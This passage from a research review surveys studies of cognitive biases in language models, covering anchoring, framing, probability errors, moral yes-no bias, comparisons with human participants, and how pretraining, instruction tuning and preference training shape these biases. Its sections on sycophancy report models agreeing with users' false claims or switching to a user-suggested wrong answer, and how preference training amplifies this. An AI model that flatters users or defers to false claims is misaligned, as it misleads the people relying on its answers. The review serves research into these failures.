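They failed because Kraishan used only five scenarios per bias. Putting one scenario to seven models ten times each gives a precise score for that scenario, but provides little evidence about other scenarios that test the same bias. For generalizing to those, there are only five observations per bias. With so few, an average must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero to pass the usual test, compared with about 2 in a large sample, even before correcting for multiple tests. Loss aversion had the largest average score, but the size of the effect varied widely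 across its five scenarios.

### Reversed biases and inheritance

If models only copied the errors in human text, their scores should be positive. Kraishan hypothesizes that later training on human preferences may have pushed models past neutral. He also hypothesizes that models may have learned to treat choosing by average winnings alone as rational, which would produce the same reversal of loss aversion. If he is right, a reviewer who checks only whether a model shows the human framing bias will conclude that it doesn't and miss that the wording still changes its decisions.

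But, as Kraishan acknowledges, Malberg and colleagues generally found biases in the *human* direction when they used the same collection of questions. Newer models, the small sample or the scoring might explain the disagreement. Malberg and colleagues usually subtract the treatment answer from the control answer. Kraishan subtracts the control answer from the treatment answer, yet he writes that he applied the test set's k, which sets the sign, as specified. Unless he also flipped k, any bias that the original researchers scored in the usual way would have the wrong sign in every model. He has released his data and code, so other researchers can check. Until they do, the reversals are weak evidence against inheritance. The comparison of more and less reasoning is safer because it does not depend on the sign.

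### Haggling with and without reasoning

Evidence that reasoning does reduce anchoring comes from Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* They had language models negotiate the prices of 161 products from an online marketplace, twice each. In one condition they told the seller to open above its target price. In another they also warned the buyer about this tactic. They scored the buyer's result as:

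(highest acceptable price − agreed price) / (highest acceptable price − buyer's target price)

For scoring, they placed the highest acceptable price 70 percent of the way from the buyer's target to the seller's. In one negotiation over an apartment, the buyer's target was $1,530 and the seller's was $2,550, so the highest acceptable price was $2,244. With GPT-4o on both sides, the price settled at $2,150 when the seller had no special instructions and at $2,450 when the seller opened high. The buyer's score fell from 0.13 to −0.29, a drop of 0.42. The table gives the average drop for four buyers.

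| Buyer | No warning | Warned of the tactic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1, reasoning (2024) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 32B (2024) | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ 32B, reasoning (2025) | 0.26 | 0.00 |

QwQ, a reasoning model that Alibaba built from Qwen2.5, resisted the high opening price better than Qwen2.5 did, with or without a warning. OpenAI's o1 did no better than GPT-4o until the researchers warned it. With the warning, when the seller opened at $2,850 for the same apartment, GPT-4o agreed to $2,400 while o1 held out for $1,950.

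These results don't establish that reasoning reduces anchoring itself. A buyer can infer something about what the seller hopes to get from an opening price, whereas a number from a wheel of fortune is irrelevant. A seller told to open high may also bargain harder afterwards. The drop could therefore reflect less anchoring, better bargaining, or both.

### Asking for several estimates

People can sometimes improve a guess by guessing again and averaging. Jhang tested whether something similar works for models by asking for five estimates in one answer, each with a weight, and taking the weighted average. For example, when asked directly how likely Tomasz was to be a truck driver in a birdwatching club, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2 percent. In the other format its estimates were 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5 percent, which gave

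0.15 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.15 × 3 + 0.10 × 5 = 1.925 percent

Before the main data collection, Jhang registered 45 tests, some to measure the biases and some to measure the effect of the new format. Eleven confirmed an effect in one direction or the other. Only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum he had said would matter, and in that test the new format made answers worse.

Under the format, the anchoring index for random anchors fell from 0.95 to 0.34 in Qwen3-8B, the most biased model, but rose from 0.04 to 0.20 in gpt-oss-120b, which had shown hardly any bias. Jhang reports these as descriptive averages, not confirmed effects.

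People who learn how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Jhang tested models for this hindsight bias with 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. The models rated how likely an outcome was without knowing whether it had happened. In separate sessions, Jhang told them that it had happened and asked them to set this aside and judge from the situation alone. When told the outcome, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and both settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash rated it *less* likely than they did without the knowledge. Gemini 3.8 Flash's ratings fell by an average of 1.9 percentage points at its low reasoning setting and 4.0 at its high one. When Jhang dropped the instruction to set the outcome aside, Claude Sonnet 5.5's ratings rose by 3.9 points. The models may have overcorrected when told to ignore the outcome, although Jhang notes that noise in the original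 ratings could also have contributed.

In an easier question, Jhang told the models that an outcome had happened and asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100 percent. Asking for five estimates increased gpt-oss-120b's average error by 10.7 points, the only large effect. Since no estimate can exceed 100, any spread among the five pulls their average below it. But the same format reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's error by 4.2 points, so the arithmetic can't be the whole explanation. For conjunctions, Jhang did not confirm any benefit or harm from the five-estimate format in any model.

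In a later experiment he compared four ways of asking for an answer, using Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 26B, Nemotron 3.5 Super and Spark X2.6. Some questions required combining a base rate with new evidence. Others came in pairs, with the same facts given as success rates in one version and failure rates in the other. For example, if 60 percent of people are in a group with a 50 percent success rate and the rest are in a group with a 40 percent rate, overall success is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 40 = 46 percent. Giving the failure rates of 50 and 60 percent instead should not change that answer. The table shows the average error and the average gap between answers to the two wordings, both in percentage points.

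| Answer requested | Base-rate error | Framing error | Gap between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 | 9.22 |
| Written arithmetic, then an estimate | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Five estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Five weighted estimates | 10.51 | 2.13 | 4.04 |

Having models write out their arithmetic almost eliminated the errors. Asking for five weighted estimates doubled the base-rate error. It seemed to help with framing, but most of that improvement came from one model, Gemma 4 26B. Unexpectedly, the request for weights changed the estimates themselves, raising the base-rate error by 2.75 points. Once the estimates were written, using the weights instead of ignoring them changed the error by only 0.05 points.

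### Why the results disagree

No one has run the same models through all of these tasks, so any explanation is partly guesswork. Some of the disagreement comes from how the studies compare models. Huang and colleagues found anchoring on 22 percent of questions for Qwen3's reasoning mode and 25 percent for DeepSeek-R1, against 27 percent for GPT-4o. But these models come from different companies and also differ in their training after pretraining, which *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) lists, along with confidence, as an influence on anchoring. Kraishan's comparisons within a model family are better controlled, especially for Claude and GPT-5.1, where he could switch reasoning on and off in the same model.

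The studies also measure different things. Huang and colleagues count a question as anchored if the anchoring index is above 0.4 and the effect is statistically reliable. A model could therefore become somewhat less anchored on every question without changing its count of anchored questions, though its score on Kraishan's measure would change. Takenami and colleagues measure money lost in a conversation that can run to 20 turns, so a buyer has many chances to recover from a high opening offer.

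The task probably matters most. Jhang's base-rate and framing questions supply everything needed to calculate the answer, and a buyer in a negotiation has a target price to refer to. A manager choosing a budget level in one of Kraishan's scenarios has no correct figure to calculate or recall. Reasoning may reduce a bias mainly when it gives the model something better to rely on than the anchor. This would fit most of the results, including o1's improvement after a warning, but it needs a direct test.

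### What a user can do in a prompt

The safest step is to leave the biasing information out of the prompt. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, show that telling a model to ignore it is a poor substitute. They gave GPT-4.1 (2025) and Qwen2.5-7B (2024) 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. They measured how far this information moved the log-odds of a "yes", where a shift of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. For GPT-4.1, the average shift was 3.85. It rose to 4.64 when they told the model to ignore race and gender, and to 9.24 when they asked what it would have decided without knowing them. These instructions reduced some of the average differences between groups, but they moved the model's individual decisions further from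 those it made without this information.

The method that worked in Christian and Mazor's tests was to put the question, without race or gender, to a fresh copy of the model and show its answer to the first copy, which usually adopted it. They tested race, gender and sycophancy, not anchors, but a number that never enters the conversation can't anchor the answer. A user can do much the same by starting a new conversation and omitting irrelevant details, though it is hard to know which details are irrelevant.

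Jhang's experiment provides good support for asking models to write out their arithmetic when a question has a calculable answer, at least for the four models he tested. The form of the request matters. In an earlier exploratory test, he made models fill in three fixed lines for a starting estimate, an adjustment for the evidence, and a final answer. This reduced Nemotron 3.5 Super's framing error from 14.9 to 10.2 points but raised Qwen3-8B's from 13.0 to 29.8.

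A user who can't avoid giving a model an anchor can add a second one on the other side of the likely answer to try to offset it. Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, tried this on GPT-4 with 12 forecasting questions that came with an expert's prediction. On one question, GPT-4 answered 68 without a prediction. When it reasoned step by step, its average answer was 75.7 after one expert's prediction and 60.9 after another's. Shown both predictions, it averaged 68.5. This worked on the eight questions where the two predictions lay on either side of the original answer. On the other four, GPT-4 stayed well away from its original answer. A user therefore needs a rough idea of the answer to be sure of choosing numbers on both sides of it.

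Warning the model about a specific tactic helped all four of Takenami and colleagues' buyers, though only QwQ recovered completely. Asking the model to restate every number in the prompt before answering has weaker support. Kraishan found that this lowered anchoring in all five scenarios tested, but by an average of only 0.015 from a starting score of 0.163, and anchoring rose in DeepSeek-V3. The p-value was .057. Five scenarios are also too few for a test that counts only the direction of change to reach significance at the 5 percent level, because all five changes would go the same way by chance 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25 percent, of the time. The instruction adds only one line to the prompt, so it may be worth trying, but the evidence is too weak to rely on it.

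Telling a model in general terms to be careful has the least support. Lou and Sun found no significant improvement when they asked GPT-4 and GPT-4o to reason step by step, state principles first, reflect on the answer, or ignore the expert. Huang and colleagues told two small 2024 models to think carefully, and the share of anchored questions rose from 34.7 to 36.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 40 to 43 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. Letting the models revise their answers made both worse. Making them set a standard for their thinking before answering cut Llama's share to 24.7 percent but not Qwen's, which was 40.8 percent.

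## Models and people given the same task

Most of the tests so far compare a model's answers with a standard, or with the same model's answers to another version of the question. They can show that a model is biased, but not whether a person would have done better. Anyone deciding whether to consult a model needs to know both. For example, a model that breaks a rule of probability in a fifth of its judgments falls short of the standard, but it would still do better than a person who breaks the rule in more than half.

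In a direct comparison, researchers give models and people the same materials. The model's error may be smaller than people's, about the same, or larger, or it may be one that people don't make. The comparison is strongest when researchers have each participant's answers to the same questions. Some researchers instead compare the model with a percentage from an older study, whose participants may have seen different wording.

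### Errors that models share with people

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. People often accept an invalid argument because they already believe the conclusion. Take "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers." The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises, since the same reasoning would prove that cats are flowers. For *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues gave logic problems to people and to models such as Chinchilla (2022) and PaLM 2 (2023). Both were more accurate when the content of a problem supported the logical answer. They differed more on one of Peter Wason's puzzles, which asks which cards to turn over to test a rule. The large models did much better than people on it, and their mistakes followed a different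 pattern.

Chen, Kirshner and colleagues (2025), in *A Manager and an AI Walk into a Bar*, tested GPT-3.5 (2022) and GPT-4 (2023) for 18 biases that matter in operations management. They compared the models' answers with the usual human answers in published experiments, not with those of a new group of managers. The models gave human-like answers in about half the tests. For example, they were overconfident but did not neglect base rates or show the sunk-cost fallacy, according to *AI Thinks Like Us*, a summary by the paper's publisher, INFORMS. GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on problems with a mathematical solution but more human-like on questions of preference, much as Bini and colleagues found with other models.

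*Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts* (Lior, Naccache and Stanovsky, 2025) collected new human answers to study framing. The researchers took 1,000 sentences from Amazon reviews, half clearly positive and half clearly negative, and had GPT-4 add a clause with the opposite sentiment to each. Five people and eleven models, including GPT-4o (2024) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025), judged whether each new sentence was positive or negative overall. Each model tended to change its verdict on the same sentences as people did, with a correlation of at least 0.52, where 1 would be a perfect match. People and every model except GPT-4o were swayed more by a positive clause added to a negative sentence than by the reverse.

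A correlation of 0.52 means the two sets of answers share only about 27 percent of their variation (0.52²), so they can still differ a lot. The added clauses also contain new information. If a prizewinner mentions losing all their friends along the way, a reader has good reason to think less of the prize. The results therefore show that models weigh mixed news roughly as people do, but not that either makes an error.

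### Fewer errors in probability

In *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023), ChatGPT did worse than people on a conjunction problem. It chose the impossible answer 18 times out of 20, compared with 10 out of 20 for people. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) found that the newer model did better than people on a much larger set of questions.

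The researchers used the answers of 553 Americans who had estimated, shortly before the 2020 presidential election, how likely Joe Biden and Donald Trump were to win particular states, alone and in combination. In November 2025 they put the same 78 questions to GPT-5 (2025) in 553 separate sessions. In each session, they told the model to answer as a person with the age, gender, education and home state of one participant, and as if the result were still unknown. They let it see only its seven most recent questions and answers, as a rough imitation of human memory.

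People rated a conjunction as more likely than one of its parts in 58.5 percent of judgments, compared with 18.8 percent for GPT-5. On "either" questions, people made the opposite error, rating the combined event as less likely than one of its parts, in 57.5 percent of judgments, compared with 18.7 percent for GPT-5. People's errors were also more extreme. In 37 percent of their conjunction errors, they rated the conjunction as more likely than both parts, compared with 0.5 percent of GPT-5's. For example, if someone gives a candidate a 60 percent chance of winning Ohio and a 30 percent chance of winning Michigan, an answer of 70 percent for winning both exceeds both figures, while 40 percent exceeds only the Michigan figure.

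The model's knowledge of the election result doesn't seem to explain its advantage. When Imannezhad and colleagues asked 100 of the simulated participants about the 2028 election, without naming candidates, the error rates fell further, to 12.9 percent for conjunctions and 14.7 percent for "either" questions.

Part of the gap may be due to noise rather than bias. The researchers counted any excess as an error, however small, so a person who places a slider carelessly will sometimes break the rule without tending to overrate conjunctions. GPT-5 may have done better simply because its answers were less noisy. The rules also test only whether answers are consistent with each other, so a model could satisfy all of them and still be badly wrong about who will win Ohio.

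### Larger errors in medical and moral advice

In *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence* (*NEJM AI*, 2024), Wang and Redelmeier tested GPT-4 (2023) and Gemini 1.0 Pro (2023) for ten biases in medical reasoning. For each bias, they wrote two versions of a short clinical case with the same facts. The models answered as 500 invented clinicians who differed in specialty, experience, gender and place of work. *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) reports that GPT-4 showed nine of the ten biases.

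| Case | Answer counted | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer surgery, described by survival or by mortality | Recommends surgery | 75% | 12% |
| Treatment followed by a bad or a good outcome | Calls the treatment inappropriate | 85% | 0% |
| Case opens with coughing blood or with a history of lung disease | Lists a clot in the lung as a possible cause | 100% | 26% |
| Screening test for a common or a rarer disease | Calculates the correct probability | 94% | 93% |

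The model's gap for surgery was 63 percentage points, compared with 34 in earlier studies of physicians. In the screening case, the model almost always calculated correctly, while clinicians often struggle with the calculation.

These figures don't establish that models in general exaggerate doctors' biases. Wang and Redelmeier took the human results from earlier publications. They also used only one case per bias, so another surgical case might have given a different gap. Gemini showed no framing effect on the same surgery case, and when a case included pressure to order a test, it became less likely to order it, the reverse of the human pattern. Both models are long out of date.

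In the first study of *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) presented 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, to 285 Americans and four models from 2023 and 2024 (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1). People often prefer doing nothing to an equivalent action, a tendency called omission bias. The models preferred inaction more strongly than people did, even when acting would help more people. They were also more altruistic than people in nine problems that set self-interest against the good of a group.

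A preference for inaction may reflect a sincere belief that causing harm is worse than allowing it, rather than an error. But Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that the models favoured inaction whether or not the action broke a moral rule, so respect for moral rules can't fully explain the preference. It appeared again in a second study with 474 people and in a third with 491 people, which used everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

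### Errors that people do not make

Cheung and colleagues' other main finding is that most of the models leaned towards answering "no" whichever way a question was worded, so rephrasing it could reverse their advice. 404 Media gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. Answering "no" to both "Do you leave the call to help?" and "Do you stay on the call rather than help?" is contradictory. Wording also had some influence on people, but they did not show this lean towards "no".

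A model that answers "no" too often might favour the word itself or the place where it appears in the list of options. Haonan Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these possibilities by giving 20 dilemmas to ten recent models. Each dilemma included a course of action that does harm or breaks a rule for the greater good. Huang asked whether the model approved of it and, separately, whether the model opposed it, and calculated:

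d = (probability of choosing the action when "yes" supports it) − (probability of choosing it when "no" supports it)

A model whose choice doesn't depend on the wording has a d of 0, and a model that always answers "no" has a d of −1. Measuring d with "yes" printed first and again with "no" printed first gives:

pull of the word = ½ × (d with "yes" first + d with "no" first)

pull of the position = ½ × (d with "yes" first − d with "no" first)

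Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) had a d of −0.91 when its reasoning was turned off and "yes" came first. Its preference for the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this, and its preference for whichever option came last accounted for −0.21. Turning reasoning on moved d about 0.70 closer to zero.

GPT-5.6 Luna (2026), also tested without reasoning, seemed almost unbiased, with a d of −0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, the model tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, whether approval or opposition, scoring +0.42 on a scale from −1 to +1. The lean towards "no" is therefore not a fixed trait of language models, and a test that only reverses the question can miss a tendency to affirm.

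Huang avoided the problem by letting models state their decisions in their own words and having a separate model classify them. Classifiers from two companies agreed that 97.5 percent of the answers made a clear choice, and they always agreed on what that choice was. A person who wants a model's advice on a dilemma can likewise ask what it would do instead of asking a yes-or-no question.

Option labels alone can distort a comparison between models and people. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' moral answers changed when the options were called "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that earlier claims about models' moral judgments could not be upheld. An apparent difference between models and people may come from the question's format, especially when researchers have tried only one.

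Wording also affected how the newer models Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 simulated people changing their minds. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), the wording of a statement about universal basic income affected how far the models' simulated beliefs moved. In people, wording influenced initial beliefs on some topics but had no significant effect on how far beliefs moved on any topic.

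### The same answer by a different process

Matching averages show only that a model and a group of people agree on the questions tested. They may agree for different reasons, and could then give different answers if the questions changed. To find out whether they reach their answers in a similar way, researchers have to check whether the same changes to the questions affect both, and whether both make mistakes on the same questions.

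A match between a model's answers and people's can be misleading, as results on Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem show. Bose found almost no framing effect in gpt-oss-120B (2025) when the prompt didn't name the experiment, because the model nearly always chose the certain option. When the prompt did name it, the model chose that option in 99.4 percent of trials about lives saved and 37.5 percent of those about deaths. Tversky and Kahneman's students showed a similar effect, but without such a cue. The model's effect was larger with invented scenarios, so it wasn't just recalling the published percentages. It may have learned how people are supposed to respond to this kind of question.

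A correct answer can mislead in the same way. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a decision model called Jev on two versions of a conjunction problem. Jev answered the original correctly in all 500 trials and an edited version incorrectly in all 500, although the same rule determines the answer to both. Evidently, Jev didn't solve the original by applying the rule.

In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), six models, including DeepSeek V3.1 (2025), imitated individual survey participants. On the Linda problem, the correlation between the participants' real answers and the models' imitations was between −0.03 and 0.03. Even if a model matched the overall error rate, its answers would not predict who made the errors.

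A lower error score does not always mean better reasoning. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) gave more than 20 models and a matched group of people 11 tasks in which two causes could produce the same effect. Most models followed the stated rules more strictly than people, who seemed to allow for causes that the question hadn't mentioned. For example, if a manual lists two faults that can stop a pump and neither is present, a strict reader will expect the pump to work, but an experienced mechanic might not, because the pump could have a fault that the manual doesn't list.

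Imannezhad and colleagues looked for differences in how people and GPT-5 reach their answers by checking which errors occurred together. Among the 553 people, conjunction errors were almost uncorrelated with errors on "either" questions (a correlation of 0.03). Across GPT-5's 553 sessions, the correlation was 0.97. They suggest that a single mechanism produces both kinds of error in GPT-5, but caution that the result may be an artefact of how rarely GPT-5 made them.

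Ordinary arithmetic could also produce this correlation. Probability theory requires that

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

which can be rearranged as

P(A) − P(A or B) = P(A and B) − P(B)

The left side is positive when the "either" answer is too low, and the right side is positive when the "both" answer is too high, so if GPT-5's answers follow this rule, the two errors must occur together and be the same size. For example, if two states have chances of 60 and 30 percent, a "both" answer of 35 percent is five points too high. The rule then gives an "either" answer of 55 percent, five points too low. The nearly equal error rates of 18.8 and 18.7 percent fit this explanation, which requires no special theory of how the model handles uncertainty.

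### Why models' answers vary less

Answers usually vary more across a sample of people than across repeated trials of one model. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) asked whether a man or a woman who had performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor. Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) answered that they were equally likely in every trial, and GPT-4o (2024) gave that answer in 99.8 percent of trials. Answers from 402 people were significantly more divided. Different models also tend to agree with one another. In Lior and colleagues' study, the variance was 0.108 among the eleven models and 0.137 among the human raters.

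A model's answers vary less than those of a human sample partly because they all come from the same network, whereas people differ in knowledge, taste and attention. The model's answers differ from one another only because the software picks tokens at random. If the model gives one answer a probability of 99 percent, asking again will rarely produce another. Training probably narrows the range further. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) point out in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that models tend to reproduce the most frequent patterns in their training text. Later training also rewards the kinds of answer that raters prefer.

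Telling a model to play different people restores little of this variety. The invented clinicians' characteristics didn't significantly affect GPT-4's biases, and the participants' ages, genders and education had little effect on GPT-5's errors. Five hundred invented clinicians are therefore closer to one respondent asked 500 times than to 500 doctors. Their answers can give a very precise estimate of how one model responds to one case, but not of how much opinions would differ in a hospital.

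Low variation can also make a bias look larger than it is. Huang describes a model's choices with the formula

p = σ((θ ± m)/s)

where p is the probability of choosing an option, θ is how strongly the model leans towards it, m is the push from the wording, and s is how gradually the choice follows the lean. The function σ converts any number into a probability. Suppose a respondent has no lean (θ = 0) and the wording pushes by 0.1. If s is 0.1, the two wordings give probabilities of 73 and 27 percent, a gap of 46 points. If s is 0.5, they give 55 and 45 percent, a gap of only 10 points, although the push is the same.

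A group of physicians who disagree with one another would behave like a respondent with a large s. GPT-4's 63-point gap on the surgery case therefore doesn't prove that the wording affected it nearly twice as strongly as it affected physicians, though the full gap would still matter to a patient who relied on its recommendation. When a respondent strongly favors one option, low variation can instead shrink the gap and hide a bias. For example, gpt-oss-120B chose the certain option almost every time under both wordings of the disease problem, but the wording may still have influenced it, just not enough to change its choice.

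## Training experiments that trace where a model's biases come from

To find out whether a model learned an error from people, researchers have to work out what each stage of training rewards and then compare models whose training differs in a known way.

### What training rewards

In pretraining, the penalty for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that a share q of writers make a particular mistake at some point in an argument, and the model gives that mistake a probability of p. Its average penalty is

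−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

which is lowest when p = q. A model that predicts text perfectly therefore makes the mistake exactly as often as people do, and reasoning better than the writers would raise its penalty.

How often a model repeats the mistake also depends on how the software picks its answers. Suppose people label pictures of faces "happy" or "sad", and 53 percent of the labels say "sad" whatever the picture shows. A model trained on these labels learns a 53 percent probability of "sad". If the software samples from the model's probabilities, it answers "sad" 53 percent of the time. If it always gives the most likely label, it answers "sad" every time. A developer has a reason to prefer the second method, because it matches the human labels 53 percent of the time, while sampling matches them only 0.53² + 0.47² = 50.2 percent of the time. Many systems use a method between the two,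 in which the developer sets a temperature, T, and the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. At T = 0.5 the model says "sad" 56 percent of the time, and at T = 0.1, 77 percent. An image classifier trained on people's judgments of faces has shown this kind of amplification.

A model that always gives the most likely answer amplifies whatever most writers do. It would always get the Linda problem wrong if 85 percent of writers fell for it, and always get it right if only 30 percent did.

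Training on human preferences adds a different reward. Developers usually assume that raters choose between answers a and b according to

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Here r is the reward, the score that a second model learns from the raters' choices. Suppose a user says something false. Answer a agrees with the user and answer b corrects the user, but the two are otherwise equally good. If raters choose answer a 60 percent of the time, the formula gives r(a) − r(b) = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The reward now includes the raters' preference for agreement, which can't be separated from quality using the score alone.

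Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how training a language model to earn this reward changes its answers. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales, where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. In the example, this multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5^β. A model that agreed with the false claim 20 percent of the time before this training would agree 27 percent of the time at β = 1, 65 percent at β = 5 and 94 percent at β = 10. But a model that agreed only 0.1 percent of the time would still agree less than 1 percent of the time at β = 5. The training amplifies the model's existing tendency to agree, so it does the least damage where the model is sure of the facts.

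The example gives every agreeing answer the same reward, but real rewards vary. Shapira and colleagues show that under strong training, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can increase agreement even if correcting answers get higher rewards on average.

Training a model on text that explains well-known biases and rewarding it for verifiably correct answers both push it away from human reasoning errors, but this protection may cover only some biases. Kraishan points out that in Knipper and colleagues' tests, the reasoning models QwQ 32B and DeepSeek-R1 resisted framing better than other models but had no comparable advantage on other biases.

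Some human-like errors may come from a model's design rather than from human data. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, gives the example of causal masking, which lets each token draw only on the tokens before it. Early information can then affect how the model processes later information, but not the reverse, which could produce order effects whatever text the model learned from.

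### Biases that appear after instruction tuning

The simplest training experiment tests a model before and after a stage of training. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) did this for three biases in models from the GPT-3, T5 and Mistral families. One was the certainty effect. In the control question, the model chooses between a 20 percent chance of $4,000 and a 25 percent chance of $3,000. The treatment question multiplies both chances by four, so the choice is between an 80 percent chance of $4,000 and $3,000 for sure. This can't change which option has the higher expected utility, but many people switch to the sure $3,000. The score is the share of treatment answers that choose the $3,000 option minus the share of control answers that do.

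OpenAI's original GPT-3 scored 0.00 on the certainty effect. An instruction-tuned successor scored 0.24, and a later one also trained on human preferences scored 0.67. Mistral 7B's score rose from 0.03 to 0.29 with instruction tuning. Belief bias (judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable) also rose in all three model families. Results were mixed for the decoy effect, in which adding a product that is clearly worse than one of two others makes people more likely to buy the one it resembles.

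These results don't show that the pretrained models reasoned well. In the decoy test, the original GPT-3 chose the last option almost every time, whatever it was. The GPT-3 models that were more accurate on the logic problems were also more biased. A model that can't follow a question is unlikely to show a bias in its answer, so instruction tuning may reveal a bias the model already had instead of creating one. Pretrained Mistral provides some evidence of this. After the researchers showed it a few unrelated choices, such as one between a white shirt and a black one, its score on the certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned version's score without examples. The other pretrained models' scores stayed close to zero.

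In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much larger changes when they added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions. The cues included a user's remark that "C is the answer", an irrelevant fact, worked examples with wrong answers, and a false record of the model's earlier answer. The researchers counted the questions where a model answered correctly without the cue but switched to the cue's wrong answer when it was added.

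| Model family | Pretrained only | After later training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B (2024) | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 (2024) | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo-2 7B (2024) | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (2024) | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

These are counts, so they also depend on how many questions each model could answer. For OLMo-2, whose developers released a copy of the model from each training stage, the researchers report rates. Among questions the model could answer, it followed the cue 5.3 percent of the time after pretraining and 57.7 percent after the first stage of tuning. Better comprehension is a less likely explanation for this increase than for the one in the earlier study, because the pretrained model had already answered these questions correctly.

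Qwen2.5 is the exception, and its pretraining may explain why. Its developers used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter the pretraining text and to write some of it, so the "pretrained" model may already have learned from tuned ones. Gupta and colleagues mention this possibility but could not test it. They required single-letter answers without reasoning, so their results may not apply to models that write out their reasoning.

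### Swapping the instruction data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) swapped the instruction data between two models to test whether its content matters or whether any such data would have the same effect, which a before-and-after comparison can't show. They chose OLMo-7B and T5-11B because both had public training data and their biases had changed in different ways after tuning. The belief scores in the table measure how much a believable conclusion helps a model accept a valid argument, and how much an unbelievable one helps it reject an invalid argument, both compared with arguments about invented things.

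| Bias | OLMo, pretrained | OLMo, tuned | T5, pretrained | T5, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

OLMo's developers had tuned it on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations with an assistant, and T5's had tuned it on Flan, which combines more than 1,000 language tasks. The researchers tuned each pretrained model on each collection. They trained 12 models in total, using three random seeds for each of the four combinations. The seed set the order of the training examples and some of the starting values. Models tuned on the same collection should have similar biases if the biases came from the instruction data, while models built from the same pretrained model should have similar biases if they came from pretraining.

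To compare whole patterns instead of single scores, the researchers wrote each model's results as a bias vector, a list of its scores on 32 biases. They took 30 of these from Malberg and colleagues' test set. Two models with similar biases have vectors that lie close together. The researchers grouped the models first by pretraining and then by instruction data, and measured how well each grouping fitted. One measure was the silhouette score:

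(b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

Here, a is a model's average distance from others in its own group, and b is its average distance from models in the other group. The average score is close to 1 for tight, separate groups and close to 0 for groups that overlap. It was 0.104 when the researchers grouped models by pretraining, 0.028 when they grouped them by instruction data, and 0.014 for random groups. Only the grouping by pretraining was statistically significant.

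The average scores for four of the biases show what this means in practice.

| Bias | OLMo with Tulu-2 | OLMo with Flan | T5 with Tulu-2 | T5 with Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Anchoring | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Belief, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Negativity | −0.20 | 0.28 | −0.19 | 0.09 |

The framing effect changed a lot with the pretrained model but little with the instruction data. Negativity bias, which is giving bad news too much weight, depended more on the instruction data, though its scores varied widely between random seeds.

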